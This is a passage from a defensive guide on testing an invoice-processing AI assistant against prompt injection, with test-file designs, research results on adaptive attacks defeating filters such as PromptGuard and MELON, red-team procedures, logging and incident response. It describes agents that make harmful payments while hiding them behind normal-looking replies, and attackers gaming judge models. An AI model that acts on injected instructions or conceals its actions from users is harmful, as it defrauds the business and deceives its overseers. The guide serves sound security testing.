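7. In a separate run, process a month of genuine past invoices and count the false alarms. This run uses real bank details, so it needs the same access controls as the live system.

Testing needs a run with all defences off, because an attack that fails against an unprotected assistant can't show whether the defences work. Turning off one defence at a time exposes weaknesses that another defence was masking. For example, if a filter stops every malicious file, the team can't tell whether the payment tool would refuse a payment that such a file requested.

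### Which files to build

| Case | What to include | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Every file type and route | PDF, Word, Excel, photo and voice note, with instructions in the text layer, page image, comments, metadata or speech | No forbidden action |
| Image inside a document | A PDF and a Word file with the instruction only in an embedded picture | No forbidden action |
| Text and image together | An email and an attachment that each look harmless alone | No forbidden action |
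| Several languages | The suppliers' own languages, and one that nobody in the office reads | No forbidden action |
| False data | Different account numbers in the text layer and on the page | Hold |
| Polite request | A printed or spoken notice of new bank details | Hold, then a call to the supplier |
| Harmless mention of injection | An invoice for a course on prompt injection, or a request to disregard an earlier invoice | Normal payment |
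| Size limits | Files just below and just above each limit, and a document of more than 100 pages | A complete check or a hold |
| No available check | A password-protected file, or an image sent to a region where the filter does not support images | Hold |

For the regional test, the team can point the copy at an unsupported region and confirm that the software holds the image. The team should also confirm that the live system uses a supported region.

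The harmless files in the test set need as much variety as the malicious ones. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on AI identity security, suggests screenshots of legitimate workflows, multilingual images, scanned contracts and images that quote instructions. The team should also make a harmless copy of each attack file with only the injection removed. If the filter flags both versions, it is probably reacting to the layout or the subject.

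Some attacks will never reach the model. In the Pictionary tests, Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's API rejected images more than 8,000 pixels tall. Counting such a rejection as a resisted attack would make the model look safer than it is, so the team needs a separate category for files that were too large or could not be delivered for some other reason.

### Judging success by what the system did

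An agent can carry out a harmful action and then give the user a normal-looking answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a contest in which part of the attackers' goal was to hide the action from the user in this way. The team should therefore score each test from the records of the simulated bank and mail server, not from the agent's reply.

For each attack, it helps to record both whether the model attempted the harmful action and whether the system completed it. If the model proposes a payment to the attacker and the payment tool blocks it, the model has failed the test even though the system as a whole has passed. Many such cases would mean that the company depends heavily on the code that blocks the payment.

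Using another model as the judge is risky when an automated attacker is trying to raise the judge's score, because that score is much easier to game than a payment record. Nasr and colleagues found that one attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which scored well without demonstrating a real weakness. They checked the attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

A single average can also hide the most important outcomes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested five harmful tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average attack success rate of 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. The invoice team should report payments, leaks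 and altered settings separately, and say how many times it tried each attack.

For harmless invoices, the team should record the share that the system held, the processing cost and the delay. It should report the delay for the slowest 5% separately, because an average of two minutes could hide a few invoices that waited all weekend for a clerk.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of its targets was Google's own Model Armor. The defences fell into four groups:

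- **Changes to the prompt:** spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO, which searches for a protective instruction.
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- **Secret checks:** DataSentinel, which tests whether a detector can still repeat a key, and MELON, which runs the agent again with a different task and looks for repeated tool calls.

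Each attack was a loop of proposing wordings, scoring the results, keeping the best and revising them. Depending on the defence, the researchers used a model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, calculations from the target's weights, or people. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the evolutionary search, which could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column shows how many legitimate tasks the agent completed.

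| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed → adapted | GPT-5 Mini: fixed → adapted | Legitimate tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
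| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a team that tested only with that attack would have given every product a perfect score. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but the agent completed barely half as many legitimate tasks with it as without a defence.

The other five defences did no better. Attack success against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 5% with the fixed attack to 96% with the search. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ, DataSentinel and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. Circuit Breakers and RPO target jailbreaks, however, and are less relevant to invoices.

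These experiments used only text, so they do not measure any defence against instructions in images or audio. The search also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are the closest to paying invoices. It left out designs such as CaMeL because an attacker usually cannot change a plan made before the agent reads the file. The search against the filters received the detector's confidence score, which someone emailing an invoice would not normally see. But people in a parallel contest defeated every challenge without knowing whether a defence was running.

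The closest evidence for images comes from Chen and colleagues. Their library of previously successful lines rarely worked on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 until the attacker revised the lines against each model. CAISI found that tailoring text attacks to a model had a similar effect. Its strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best new attack built for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attacks on some office tasks and measured them on others, so the attacks were not simply fitted to the test tasks.

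A fixed set can also exaggerate the danger if it contains only attacks that worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest in which just over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded, or about 3%. The benchmark its organisers built from those data achieved nearly 100% success on every agent tested. The invoice company could not use either percentage to predict how its own system would fare.

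### Running an authorised adaptive test

An adaptive test needs people who try to defeat this particular system. The company should separate four roles, though in a small firm one person may fill more than one of them.

| Role | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Owner | Authorises the test in writing, lists the systems it covers and checks the model provider's rules |
| Attackers | Revise files in response to what the system does; did not build the defences |
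| Referee | Scores attempts from the payment and mail records |
| Operator | Watches for contact with real systems and can stop the test |

The attackers should receive a full description of the defences. Secrecy may slow a real attacker down, but a payment system shouldn't depend on it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with a description of how it works.

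People and automated searches find different weaknesses. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, human testers together succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%. Among the testers who attempted every scenario, the best one succeeded in 75%. A company that can afford only one tester should therefore add an automated search.

Zhang and colleagues hired their human testers through a specialist company for about $139 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour test of the invoice assistant would cost about $5,600, plus model fees and the time needed to build the copy. An automated text search could start with 200 queries per scenario, since Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. They expected several independent searches to work better than one long one. Image attacks may need more queries, because Repeat-After-Me used up to 1,600 per task.

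The attackers should also try each successful wording on other routes, because developing attacks only on the route under test can miss stronger ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4 mini, attacks developed as text and then drawn as images succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% for attacks developed as images.

If the company is comparing two models, it should develop attacks on the more resistant one first. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on resistant models often transferred to weaker ones, but not the other way around. The competition covered 13 models and more than 250,000 attempts, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

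The team should fix the stopping rule before it starts:

- Stop the whole test immediately if a file, message or payment leaves the copy.
- End work on a scenario after a forbidden outcome that the referee can reproduce, save the evidence and move to the next scenario.
- Otherwise, continue until the agreed hours or queries run out, even if the early attempts all fail.

After the developers fix a weakness, the attackers need a new budget to revise their attacks, because resending the original file would test only whether the developers had blocked it. The company should encrypt the attack files and keep them out of ordinary mailboxes, where another AI assistant might read them.

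### What no successes in 300 tests means

Suppose the team runs 300 independent attack tests and none succeeds. If each attack had probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* tests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. If the company receives 48 malicious invoices a year, a true success rate of 1% would mean about one successful attack every two years.

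| Independent tests | Upper bound with no successes | Upper bound with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

This works only if the tests are independent. Sending 30 files ten times each produces 300 results, but if each file nearly always works or nearly always fails, the bound is closer to 9.5% than 1%. Spreading 300 different files evenly over ten routes also gives a bound of 9.5% for each route. The riskiest routes, such as page images that arrive with a matching email, should therefore get more than an equal share of the files.

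The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, however large the sample. AgentDojo's fixed attack failed in all 80 scenarios on GPT-5 Mini without a defence, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the success rate of an attacker who never revises the attack. The adapted search then succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a test on 300 harmless invoices produced none, the true rate could still be 1%, or 40 false alarms among the 4,000 invoices that arrive each month. Logging for a month without blocking gives a much better estimate because it covers all 4,000.

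### Logging and scanners that fail silently

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool and API calls. For the invoice assistant, a useful record of each run contains:

- the original email and attachments
- the exact text, images and audio that each model received
- the model's name and version, and its output
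- each filter's version, settings, verdict and errors
- every tool call, including refused and failed ones
- each clerk's decision, with the payment details shown at the time

Failed tool or API calls deserve their own alert. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so these failures may reveal an early attempt. One refused payment could be a typing error, but three from the same sender in a day would justify investigating.

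The company should keep the log on a system that the assistant can't edit. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker on a chat channel could delete the malicious message after it worked, so the company needs its own copy. The log will also contain bank details and injections that still work, so staff should restrict access to it and avoid giving it to an AI assistant that has tools.

A scanner fails open if files still reach the model when the scan doesn't happen. The safest rule is to hold every file the scanner hasn't explicitly marked as clean, not just those it flags. Developers can test this rule in a test copy of the system by disconnecting the scanner, delaying its response and making it return an error.

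The live system needs checks too, because a setting or a vendor's service may change. Every hour, software can compare a digital fingerprint of each item that reached the model with the fingerprints in the filter's log. If 190 items reached the model in a day and only 171 have a verdict in the log, 19 went unscanned. Sorting those 19 by file type may show that they were all photos.

That comparison won't detect a scanner that returns "clean" without checking the file. The team can catch this by sending test invoices every day, one in each file type, that the filter is known to flag. Each invoice should name a dummy supplier with no bank account. If one gets through, the software should pause payments and alert somebody.

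### When to repeat the tests

Fixed test sets help a team find out whether something has broken. The team should run its set after any change to the model, filters, gateway, extraction software, tools or system instructions. It should also run the set weekly, because a provider can update a service without any change to the company's own code. If a file that used to pass now fails, the team should investigate.

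A new adaptive test makes sense before launch, after the model changes, and before the assistant gets another tool or a higher payment limit. Otherwise, once a year is a reasonable minimum for a company of this size. A newly published attack on the same type of model may justify a shorter test sooner. The team should keep some of its test files private, because developers may train their models and filters on public ones.

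### Responding to a confirmed injection

1. Turn off the assistant's payment and email tools. If money has left, call the bank at once and ask it to recall the payment.
2. Preserve the email, files, logs and current settings before anyone cleans up.
3. Search the logs for the same sender, file fingerprint, account number and unusual tool calls. The first invoice that staff notice may not be the first that worked.
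4. Compare the assistant's instructions, memory, supplier records and stored documents with an earlier trusted copy, and restore anything that changed.
5. Replace any password or access key that the assistant could have disclosed.
6. Call the supplier on a number already in its record, since someone may have broken into its mailbox. If personal data leaked, check the legal deadline for reporting it.
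7. Fix the weakness, add the file and several variations to the test set, and run the tests before turning the tools back on.

Deleting the malicious email would not undo a change like the one in the OpenClaw attack, so the stored data would also have to be restored, a step that is easy to overlook. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the same warning about injections in persistent memory and document collections.

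### What NIST, the NCSC and OWASP recommend

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of risks for applications that use language models. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row in the August 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's separate testing guide, first published in November 2025, covers the application, model, data and infrastructure, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*.

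| Guidance | Most useful advice for the invoice team | Images and audio |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, part of NIST | Build new attacks for each system, repeat them, and report each harmful task separately | Not discussed in either post |
| David C, for the UK's NCSC | Restrict actions with ordinary software, keep detailed logs, and watch for failed calls | Not discussed |
| OWASP's 2026 risk list | Design the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model | Names both as ways to deliver an injection |
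| OWASP's testing guide | Test indirect injection and the limits on an agent's behaviour separately | Neither appears in the titles of its 32 tests |

OWASP's risk list is the most explicit about images and audio. Respan, a software vendor, quotes the list's entry on prompt injection as naming an image and an audio track among the possible carriers. Invicti describes injection through images, audio and video as "mostly undefended". This is consistent with the small number of image filters on sale, but Invicti sells security testing and gives no measurements to support the claim.

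OWASP also examined 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten on those records alone, but it came first because a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking. Invicti attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to successful defences. However, the records came from public vulnerability databases, where an unnoticed invoice fraud would not appear.

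The advice from CAISI and the NCSC applies to any type of file, since attackers can revise a picture or a recording just as they can revise text. But the advice doesn't specify which image or audio cases to build, and OWASP has no separately titled test for either. The invoice team will have to write those cases itself, starting with the file types its suppliers send.
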